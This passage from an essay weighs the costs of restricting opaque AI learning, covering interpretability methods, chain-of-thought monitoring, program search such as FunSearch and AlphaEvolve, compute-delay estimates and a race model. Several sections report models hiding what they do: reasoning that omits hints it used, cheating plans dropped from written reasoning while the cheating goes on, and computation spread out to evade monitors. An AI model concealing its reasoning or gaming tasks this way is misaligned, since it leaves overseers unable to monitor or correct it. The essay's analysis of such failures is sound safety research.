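It is less clear how much less opaque these models would be. People can't label examples of 100,000 concepts by hand, so developers have to use automatic labels or let training find concepts for people to name later. Sinha and Zhang say that people have less reason to trust concepts found through training. Even hand-labelled concepts can have *leakage*, where a concept's value carries extra information that helps with the final answer. The value for joint space, for example, might also carry information about the patient's age. In one study Sinha and Zhang cite, researchers covered up the part of an image that showed a concept, and the models still gave values for it. Other researchers altered images so that the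 concepts changed while the answer did not. Sinha and Zhang compared ten designs and found none that dealt with all the problems they list. These studies mostly used image classifiers, so such failures could be more or less common in language models.

### Reasoning in text

Chain of thought makes a model partly transparent without any change to its network, because the model writes out the steps of a long calculation. This readability at first had a negative alignment tax. Developers adopted chain of thought because models solved more problems when they wrote out their reasoning.

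Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without producing a readable step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the smallest Gemma 3 model can do at most 4,490 steps in sequence before it produces its next token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it could do up to about 4.5 million steps in total.

A low number limits how much a model can work out without writing it down, but the written reasoning can still be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Written reasoning can also become less informative as developers train new models. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become harder for people or other AI systems to monitor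 for problems.

OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model when its written reasoning included plans to cheat on programming tasks taught it to leave out the plans and keep cheating. A developer who wants to use the reasoning as evidence of what a model is doing therefore has to avoid rewarding or penalising what it says, and give up whatever improvements that training would bring. No one has published a good estimate of how large those improvements would be.

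### Reasoning in internal vectors

Developers could also stop using text for the intermediate steps. In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta proposed in 2024, the model feeds a list of internal numbers back into itself instead of choosing a token. One of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens can carry at most about 16 bits of information. GPT-2's internal list has 768 numbers, which can carry over 12,000 bits if each number is stored in 16 bits. Each pass that feeds the list back also adds to the opaque serial depth.

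Coconut's developers trained versions of GPT-2 to reason either in text or in internal lists of numbers. On school maths problems, the text version got about 43% right and the internal version got 34%, though the internal version needed only about a third as many steps. On a logic puzzle that requires choosing between branching paths, the internal version got 97% and the text version 78%. Both versions were tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how much performance a leading model would lose by reasoning in text. But they show that the loss can be large on some tasks, which gives developers a reason to keep working on internal reasoning.

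Some models fall between these two designs, with intermediate steps that look like text but may not be readable. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of unfinished text and revises all of it over as many as 48 rounds, passing both draft tokens and internal numbers from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound on its opaque serial depth of 23,571 steps if people can read what passes between rounds, about 1.1 times the 21,235 for a similar model that writes one token at a time. If people can't read it, the bound is roughly 48 times as large. The network is the same in both cases, so almost all of the difference depends on whether what passes between rounds is judged to be readable.

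Redwood Research discusses several ways of making that judgement in its own version of the measure. Under one of them, a model that reasons in invented symbols that correspond to no human words would count as no more opaque than one that reasons in English, while Coconut and diffusion models would count as highly opaque. Redwood Research suggests that a definition like this might still be useful if it caught the kinds of opaque reasoning that developers are most likely to adopt, but a law that used it would allow models to reason in invented symbols.

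### Understanding an ordinary model after training

If developers could work out what a finished dense model had learned, the restriction would be unnecessary, because they could build their most competitive model and inspect it before release.

Researchers trying to make a language model less opaque often train a *replacement model*, which imitates part of the original network. It uses many more units, but few are active at any moment, so each is more likely to represent one thing. Barez and colleagues say that one such method can take thousands of processor-hours for a model with nine billion parameters, and that scaling it to the largest models is currently intractable.

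Yet this is little compute compared with training the original model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a nine-billion-parameter model on eight trillion tokens takes roughly 300,000 hours on an H100. The replacement would add at most a few per cent to that, whereas weight-sparse training would multiply it by at least 100. However, the readable parts of a sparse model produce its output themselves, while a replacement is a second model that might reach the same output in a different way. The original could therefore still be deceptive even if researchers find no sign of deception in the replacement.

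Barez and colleagues list other weaknesses. A monitor gives no warning when it stops tracking the concept it was built for, and a capable model might learn to spread out its computation so that nobody can find it. Researchers have also had successes, detecting bad behaviour from models' internal numbers when ordinary tests missed it. But they had trained the models to behave badly and hide it, so they knew what they were looking for. The review concludes that the field has mostly assumed, without testing, that understanding a model makes it safer.

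Gao and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* at every layer that translate between the two models' internal numbers. They then changed the value in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The researchers suggest training a sparse model only on a narrow subject that matters for safety, such as deception, which would take far less computation than explaining everything the dense model does. These results are preliminary and come from four-layer models.

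### Filan's hope and Shah's reply

In 2020 two AI safety researchers, Daniel Filan and Rohin Shah, argued about how much developers would have to give up to get this kind of understanding. Shah later helped define opaque serial depth. Filan wanted developers to be able to check, before using a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. He doubted that people could design capable and transparent systems by hand, and took this to be a lesson of Sutton's essay. He hoped instead that training could also reward transparency, "with little or no cost to performance". Neural networks often do well under tight constraints, and many different models perform about equally well, so some of those models might be readable.

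Shah replied that this was like saying there are so many professional basketball players that some of them must be short. Filan pointed out that one had been 1.60 metres tall. Shah also looked at an experiment Filan had cited, in which researchers trained networks to behave like small decision trees. On recognising a type of speech sound, the network had an AUC of about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

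Shah's main objection was the cost of human oversight. Olah's team had spent years studying one image classifier, which Shah estimated as ten years of work at $250,000 a year, or $2.5 million. The network cost about $50 to train, so understanding it cost 50,000 times as much as making it. He agreed that the ratio should fall as researchers gained experience and training became more expensive. But he expected larger models to be harder to understand per unit of size, in which case people's time would make up a growing share of the total cost. Even if everything went well and the effort grew only in proportion to size, he thought a transparent system might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one, though he admitted he had made this number up.

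Filan answered with a calculation based on research into how language models improve with scale. In that research, a model's error falls as C^(−0.05), where C is the cost of training, and as N^(−0.08), where N is the number of parameters. If both hold, C grows as N^1.6, so a model with ten times the parameters costs about 40 times as much to train. If understanding it takes only ten times the effort, the share of the budget spent on understanding falls by a factor of four. Shah thought the estimate of training cost was reasonable but doubted that understanding would scale so well, because models that are better than people will use concepts people don't have, and any simplified account of a network leaves out details that may matter. Filan agreed that a hundredfold cost would probably be too much.

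The sparse models support half of Filan's hope. They show that training can reward a form of transparency and produce a network with parts that people can trace in full, but they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The low end of that range happens to match the figure Shah invented, although his figure was for the work of understanding a model, which the range doesn't include. Sparse attention, and perhaps Steerling, add little computation, which is closer to what Filan wanted, but they leave much more of the model opaque.

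Shah's worry about human labour has held up less well for simple cases. At his rate of pay, a day spent on one of Gao and colleagues' circuits costs about $1,000, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't need people to inspect each weight. A language model wrote the descriptions, and a fixed formula tested them against the network's behaviour, so people didn't have to trust the model. But these methods explain how small models close brackets and quotation marks, and even there most of the weights failed the test. Nobody has tried them on a model that has learned things its examiners don't know, which is where Shah expected the cost to be highest.

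## Using opaque models to write transparent programs

Developers can build a whole system in much the same way that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim described single weights. A language model writes many candidate programs, an automatic test scores them, and developers deploy only the one with the highest score. Opaque learning then helps design the system but plays no part while it runs. If this worked for every task, the restriction would reduce competitiveness very little, because developers could use the best opaque models and still deploy only programs that people can read.

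### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was the first clear case. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to an open problem about points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. A *cap set* is a collection of such points with no three on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. The problem is to find the largest one. (The card game Set is the version with four coordinates, and at most 20 cards can lie on the table without containing a valid set.)

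People wrote most of the program. Their skeleton adds points one at a time, always taking the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch had to supply only the function that assigns priorities. It began with a function that gave every point a priority of zero, then repeated four steps:

1. Pick two stored functions, favouring short ones with high scores.
2. Show both to a language model, the worse one first, and have it write a third.
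3. Run the skeleton with the new function and count the points in the resulting set.
4. Store the function with its score, or discard it if it crashed, took too long or produced an invalid set.

The language model wrote about a million functions. With eight coordinates, the best function produced a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. With three to seven coordinates, FunSearch only matched the best known results.

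The winning function is a page of simple conditions. One multiplies a point's priority by 1.5 if the point's second and last coordinates are equal. A programmer can follow every line but can't tell from the code why the number is 1.5. However, the researchers noticed that the function repeatedly compared coordinates in mirrored positions. They used this pattern to rewrite the cap set by hand as four groups of 128 points, each with a stated condition, and came to understand the set better than they understood the function that had found it.

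Reading the code also improved the results. On a related problem, the researchers saw that a winning function treated the coordinates in four groups of three alike. By searching only for solutions with this kind of symmetry, they raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2184 to 2.2202. This was a small step, since the bound was 2.2180 before FunSearch and the best upper bound is 2.756, but an opaque solver would not have revealed the symmetry to them.

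FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one by one. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for "best fit", a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. The new rules mostly follow one idea that is easy to explain. They use the fullest bin only if the item fits very tightly, since a small gap would probably stay empty. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared these rules only with simple rules written by people, so we can't tell from this result how they would do against a neural network trained to pack bins.

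### AlphaEvolve and Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, uses much the same loop with stronger language models. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system can rewrite hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs thousands of attempts, whereas FunSearch improved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions.

Google used an early version to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. The winning program has seven lines and calculates

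score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, although the scheduler has other objectives too. If a job would take half of each, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory, the score is −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25. The rule therefore prefers machines with plenty of room on which the job would use up both resources evenly. The rule also can't assign a job to an unsuitable machine, because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found capable of running the job.

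Google tested the rule on a simulator built from records of past jobs, then introduced it in all its data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose the rule over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced an opaque network, because the rule performed better and was easier to understand, debug and predict. If they are right, the alignment tax was negative. However, they give no scores for the opaque alternative, and they were describing their own product.

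Other AlphaEvolve programs are much harder to understand. One searched for ways to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers and found a method that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. AlphaEvolve had changed this search program 15 times, adding several kinds of random noise and a term that replaces values at random. People can read these changes and still not know why they led to the better method. But they don't have to trust the program, since anyone can check the method it found by working through the algebra.

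### Planning heuristics

The best direct test of competitiveness comes from automated planning, where a program finds a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Most planners search through possible situations, guided by a *heuristic*, a formula that estimates how far each situation is from the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write 25 heuristics in Python for each of eight kinds of problem. For each kind, they kept the heuristic that solved the most training tasks and tested it on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger. In the block-stacking problems, for example, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. Each planner had 30 minutes per task.

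| Heuristic | Origin | Planning software | Tasks solved, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF | People | Simple Python planner | 243 |
| Additive, the best traditional one | People | Optimised C++ planner | 324 |
| Best previous learned heuristic | Statistical learning on each kind of problem | Optimised C++ planner | 371 |
| DeepSeek R1's heuristics | Language model | Simple Python planner | 373 |

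The programs written by DeepSeek R1, a language model from early 2025, did about as well as the best learned heuristic despite running on much slower software. Generating all 200 cost about $6. The search accepts only valid plans, so a bad heuristic could slow it down but couldn't produce a wrong answer.

Most of this success came from two kinds of problem, block stacking and a puzzle about picking up spanners. Without them, the best traditional heuristic solved 250 tasks and DeepSeek R1's programs solved 237. R1's programs solved 30 tasks on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, against 43 for the best traditional heuristic, and four against 14 on a floor-painting problem. Faster software might have closed some of these gaps. The learned heuristic came from statistical methods rather than a large neural network, so the comparison doesn't test readable programs against the most opaque kind of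 competitor.

The block-stacking heuristic is easy to follow. For each misplaced block, it adds one, plus two for every block on top of it, so a misplaced block with three others on it adds seven. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same approach to problems with numerical quantities, using programs written in Rust, and reports that it matches leading planners in many cases.

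### Games written as code

A language model can also write the world model that a search algorithm uses. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model received a game's written rules and records of a few random games. It wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, calculate the effect of each and decide when the game is over. Automatic tests checked these functions against the records, and the language model corrected the code until every test passed or it ran out of attempts. Monte Carlo tree search then used the code to choose moves.

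The language model also wrote functions to judge positions, which AlphaZero does with a neural network. The game records don't include the value of each position, so the researchers couldn't test these functions for correctness. Instead, they held tournaments to select the best. The resulting programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model at the time, in nine of ten games. Four of the games were new, and five involved hidden information, as in poker.

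Gemini 2.5 Pro was a fairly weak opponent because it chose moves directly and had no special training for these games. Lehrach and colleagues note that language models playing this way often make illegal moves. To find out how much playing strength is lost by using the readable program, researchers would have to test it against an AlphaZero-style network trained on the same games.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports a similar advantage at Connect Four, where code plus search won 29 games to one against the language model that had written the code. All the experiments cost about $2 in model fees. But passing the tests didn't guarantee that the code was right. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break to a small board game, which decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. A program without the tie-break agreed with every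 recorded move in its tests, yet scored only 40.4% against an opponent that knew the full rules. When both players knew the full rules, they split the points almost evenly, at 49.5%.

The expected damage from a missing rule is

danger = loss in play × (1 − r)^N

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the test. Here the loss in play is 0.091. A test of 20 random games has a 60% chance of missing the rule, for an expected loss of about 0.055. With 100 games, the chance falls to 8% and the expected loss to 0.007. Larger tests therefore catch such an error more often, but they didn't help the language model correct it. It translated the rules it was given into code and never worked out the missing one from examples.

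In another game, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner exposed an error. People can also find a missing rule by comparing the code with the rulebook, which they couldn't do with MuZero's hidden states.

### Checking a result without understanding its author

People can trust these programs for different reasons. They can understand Google's scheduling rule, although nobody has proved that it is the best one. They can verify the 48-multiplication method without understanding how the search found it. Some safety proposals rely entirely on verification, so they would allow opaque learning even in a running system.

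*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people can require "even inscrutable AI systems" to prove that the actions they recommend are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or some other quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If a checker rejected every action that lacked a valid proof, it would matter much less whether the system proposing the actions was opaque.

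Mathematics is the best example of this working. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems by Astra, a model it had not yet released. Finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten Lean proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks a step left unproved.

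OpenAI submitted ordinary written proofs to a mathematics challenge in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A Lean proof largely removes that need. Mathematicians still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, because Lean's checker can't determine whether they match the manuscript's claims. But they don't have to know how the model works or even follow the proof.

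Outside mathematics, the hard part is writing the world model and the specification. A proof about Aguilar Martín's board game could be valid for the program without the tie-break but false for the real game. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubted that provably safe general AI is feasible. He thought a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and he expected any design simple enough to prove safe to need far too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by requiring the world model to include only as much detail as the specification needs. A proof that a robot arm stays inside its cage needs a model of only the arm and the cage. It is much harder to specify the outcomes that a political adviser must never cause.

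*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their world models and build simplified versions that a verifier can analyse. People would then not have to write the models, but someone would have to determine how much the simplified version differs from the learned model, and how much the learned model differs from the world.

### Tasks without a score, and perception

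Program search also depends on a good automatic test. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the test is fast, the score shows how much better one program is than another, and people can provide a program skeleton with one part left to improve. AlphaEvolve works with slower tests and can rewrite more of the program, but it still needs an automatic score, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand.

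Even experts can find it hard to write the test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how specialists using AlphaEvolve worked for many months to discover hidden constraints and find scores that guided the system to valid solutions. Some of the labour saved on writing the program therefore goes into specifying what it should do. For a system that gives legal advice or comforts a patient, months of work might still not produce a score that anyone would trust.

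Perception is difficult for a different reason. Scoring a program that recognises chairs in photographs is easy, but nobody knows of a short one that does it well. Systems that used hand-designed visual features lost badly to a deep network in the 2012 ImageNet contest. A language model might design better features than people did, but there is no good evidence yet that a program using them could match a modern network.

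A language model could instead write a program that trains a network. Novikov and colleagues illustrate AlphaEvolve with a short program that defines and trains an image classifier. Running this readable code produces an opaque network. A rule that required only readable source code would therefore permit almost any neural network. To have much effect, the rule would also have to cover whatever the program learns when it runs.

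### Programs too long to read

A seven-line program is easy to check, but many useful programs have hundreds of thousands of lines. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of Zig code when its creator, Jarred Sumner, decided to rewrite it in Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would need a year. Sumner instead spent about three hours preparing the work with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then used Claude for much of the rewriting. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a model the company had not yet released.

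Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since June 2026. Sumner reported that startup was 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found signs of an unreleased version of Bun, which supported this account.

This is good evidence that a language model can rewrite a large program successfully, but the evidence comes from people using the program, not understanding it. If the Rust version is about as long as the old one and a careful reviewer gets through 500 lines an hour, reading it once would take about 1,070 hours, or nearly 27 working weeks. Engineers can look up any part of it, which they can't do with a neural network, but they may have to combine facts from many distant parts to predict its behaviour in an unusual case. Bun was easier to test than an entirely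 new program of the same size, because developers could compare its behaviour with the old version's.

Reviewers are already struggling with much smaller changes. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues studied a company before and after it introduced a "2x mandate" for AI-assisted programming. The share of proposed code changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. After the mandate, the typical AI-written change was longer, at 66 lines instead of 41. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and drew 9% more comments from people, after allowing for differences in size, author and date. The people who did review these changes seem to have taken them seriously, but the company kept up by letting more changes skip human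 review rather than by speeding it up.

Other figures suggest that review is least common where automation is most extensive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Among heavy users of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%, although it was only about 50% even before such agents were common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review.

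Reviewers can use AI to cope with the volume. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using it to understand changes or guide their review. This may well help them find more mistakes. But a developer who approves a program based on an AI's explanation is again relying on an opaque model, even if every line of the program is readable. None of these studies measured how well people understood the code they approved.

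### Whether the opaque part has only moved

Google's scheduling rule satisfies the restriction by every measure of opaque learning. It has no learned parameters, no opaque model makes its decisions, and engineers can delete the language model that wrote it without affecting the data centres. The language model only proposed a formula, which people could read before they used it. The heuristics for block stacking and bin packing meet the restriction in the same way.

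For longer programs, the answer depends on how much people trust the model that wrote them. A model may mistakenly leave out a rule that the tests don't cover, as in Aguilar Martín's game, and a deceptive model could put a flaw there on purpose. Such a flaw is far easier to hide in half a million lines than in seven. If nobody reads the program and no proof rules the flaw out, people are still relying on the opaque model, even though it no longer runs.

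The approach also works better for a fixed task than for a general assistant. Google could search for a scheduling rule once and use it billions of times. An assistant that gets a new request every few minutes would have to interpret each one, write a program for it and often devise a way to test that program. The programs might all be short and readable, but the opaque language model would have to keep running to write them.

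## Who would bear the cost under competition, regulation and agreement

Where nobody can replace an opaque model with a readable program, restricting opaque learning would leave someone worse off. A company that accepted the restriction alone would lose sales. A law would spread the loss across every firm it covers and their customers. If all developers agreed to the restriction, none would fall behind the others, but everyone would wait longer for the benefits of AI. The loss in each case depends on how far a restricted system would lag behind an unrestricted one.

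### From a compute multiple to a delay

*Effective compute* is the computation used in training, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose the effective compute of the best unrestricted systems grows g-fold every year, and a restricted system needs M times as much computation to do equally well. With the same budget, a restricted developer then matches what unrestricted developers could do when they had 1/M of today's effective compute. Going back one year divides effective compute by g, so the number of years is

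delay = ln M / ln g

If M is 100, the low end of the estimate by Gao and colleagues for small weight-sparse models of Python code, the delay is about 1.7 years. This takes g as 15, the product of two growth rates. Training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. Better algorithms contribute a further factor of about three a year, according to research on the years 2012 to 2023 cited in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The delay in years is ln 100 / ln 15, or 4.61 / 2.71.

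The factor for algorithms is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of around three to four times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates six, with a range from one to 50 depending on which family of models it uses. MIRI's figure is 16 to 60 for the cost of reaching a level that someone else has already reached, which is roughly what a restricted developer would do. The table gives the delay in months for several combinations, keeping the factor of five for training compute.

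| Compute multiple | No algorithmic progress (g = 5) | 3× a year (g = 15) | 6× a year (g = 30) | 50× a year (g = 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 34 | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 31 | 24 | 15 |

Each tenfold increase in the multiple adds the same number of months to the delay, so even a large error in the multiple has only a moderate effect. A developer could also shorten the delay by spending more. With a multiple of 100, outspending rivals tenfold would cut it from 20 months to 10. But few could afford this, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of leading training runs is already rising 3.5-fold a year. If companies stopped raising their budgets, growth would come only from chip performance per dollar, which improves 1.49-fold a year, and algorithms, which improve threefold. The delay for a multiple of 100 would then be 3.1 years.

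The formula also covers only when a sparse model would arrive. Gao and colleagues' multiple applies to running a model as well as training it, so a sparse model that arrived 20 months late would still need 100 times as much computation per answer as an equally capable dense one. At the current rate of improvement, chips alone would take more than 11 years to offset that difference, and rivals would have the same cheaper chips.

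### What the formula assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that a multiple measured on small models also holds for the largest ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail badly. The researchers compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, using models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers extrapolate a multiple of about 77 at the training budgets of 2017.

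In the same experiments, however, the multiple between a modern Transformer and one without most of the improvements made since 2017 hardly changed with scale. Nobody has measured how the multiple for sparse models changes with scale. If it doubled with every tenfold increase in training compute, sparse models would fall about two months further behind each year.

The formula also holds only if restricted developers benefit from every new algorithm. If they got the fivefold growth in computation but none of the threefold growth from algorithms, they would start 20 months behind and fall nearly five months further behind every year. This could happen if progress came mainly from a few large changes that the restriction ruled out. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two changes: the move to Transformers and a better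 balance between model size and training data. The better balance would help any developer, but a new kind of network might be harder to make readable than the Transformer.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a working method already exists. It leaves out the years researchers might spend inventing one, and it doesn't cover the possibility that restricted systems stop improving before they reach the target level.

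### How far behind companies already are

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a real example of a smaller lag. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with.

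Even six months may understate the gap between open and closed models. Epoch reports progress of 14 points a year on its index of many benchmarks, and at that rate the average gap of eight points corresponds to nearly seven months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

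Results on computer security are similar. In its summer 2026 tests, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found the best open-weight model four to seven months behind, down from a previous six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on such tasks at six to seven months. CAISI, the American government's counterpart, described GLM-5.2, then the leading open-weight model, as "still significantly less capable" at security work than the strongest closed American models.

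The central estimate of 20 months for a restricted model is therefore three to five times as long as most of these lags. On Epoch's index, it would be a gap of about 24 points, the same as between the first version of GPT-4 and GPT-5. With g at 15, the formula converts a lag of four to seven months into a compute multiple of only 2.5 to 5. A restricted model would need a multiple in that range to be no further behind than today's open-weight models. Sparse models have far higher multiples, but models built on named concepts might be closer to that range if Steerling's results held up under an equal comparison.

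### When being late decides the outcome

A lag matters most where customers can easily switch to the best product. Epoch AI reports in *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (2026) that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. This fits a winner-take-most market, but some of these firms give their best models away, so the lag may not explain the difference in revenue.

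In security and war, the opponent determines how capable a system must be. In one study from Epoch AI's collection, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender limited to AI from 20 months ago would be over a year behind the model that any attacker can download. The defender would have that disadvantage even if no other company were competing for its customers.

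Automated AI research could widen a lead if restricted developers can use only their own models, because the leader's better models would raise its growth rate first. If everyone's research sped up equally, the delay would shrink. At 225-fold growth a year, a multiple of 100 would mean a delay of 10 months instead of 20. A lead might not grow without limit, however. According to a report by Phil Trammell listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results.

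A readable model's late arrival matters much less to buyers who need a fixed standard of work or for whom mistakes are expensive. If a wrong decision costs a hospital $1 million and a readable model cuts the chance of one by 0.01 percentage points, the hospital should be willing to pay up to $100 more per decision for it. Kidney allocation and self-driving cars have some of these features. But such buyers will pay for readability only if it prevents errors or helps them defend a decision, and an older opaque model may also meet the standard at a lower price.

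### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a formal model of the competitive pressure that Christiano described. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

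A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that a team lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting precautions when gain and loss are equal:

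s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions. The table sets μ to 1, so that skill can make as much difference as precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

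More rivals and more enmity increase the danger here and, more surprisingly, so does more information. When every team knows its position in the race, the leader takes only the precautions its lead allows, equal to the lead divided by the level of enmity. A close race then becomes dangerous, because the leader can't slow down without risking its lead.

The alignment tax affects μ, which is the largest lead that skill can give one team, divided by the delay from taking full precautions. Suppose full precautions delay a team by 1.7 years, and differences in skill put two bitter rivals at most six months apart. Then μ is about 0.3, each team takes about 15% of full precautions, and disaster follows 85% of the time. If full precautions delayed a team by only three months, μ would be 2 and both teams would take them in full.

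These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster and that full precautions always prevent one, and nobody has shown either for opaque learning. It also assumes a single prize and leaves out customers, courts and governments. Its useful result is that making a restriction cheaper can change whether rivals adopt it at all, as well as saving money. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology, mergers and common aims, and favouring technical approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks.

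### Rules that require transparent models

A regulator could require simple models instead of leaving the choice to competing firms. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask when this would be worse than allowing complex models and regulating a short summary of each. In their model, a lender wants accurate predictions and a regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups. The regulator can't understand the whole model, but can see a linear regression of its predictions on a few chosen variables, and can dictate the coefficients.

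Under either rule, the regulator controls the part of the model that those few variables capture. A simple-models rule throws away everything else. A summary rule keeps it, including any part that serves the lender against the regulator. Complex models are therefore better for the regulator whenever

unexplained part of (lender's ideal − regulator's ideal) < unexplained part of the regulator's ideal

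where "unexplained" means the average squared error left after the best linear fit. If the two sides disagree only about how to treat a home-equity credit line, fixing the coefficient on that variable settles the dispute and leaves the lender free to use hundreds of others. The proof assumes that both sides measure loss by squared error and that the regulator knows the distribution of the data.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012, holding out a fifth of the files for testing. The complex model used boosted trees with 518 variables, and the simple one was a linear regression with five. Lenders approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

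| Model | Mean squared error | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
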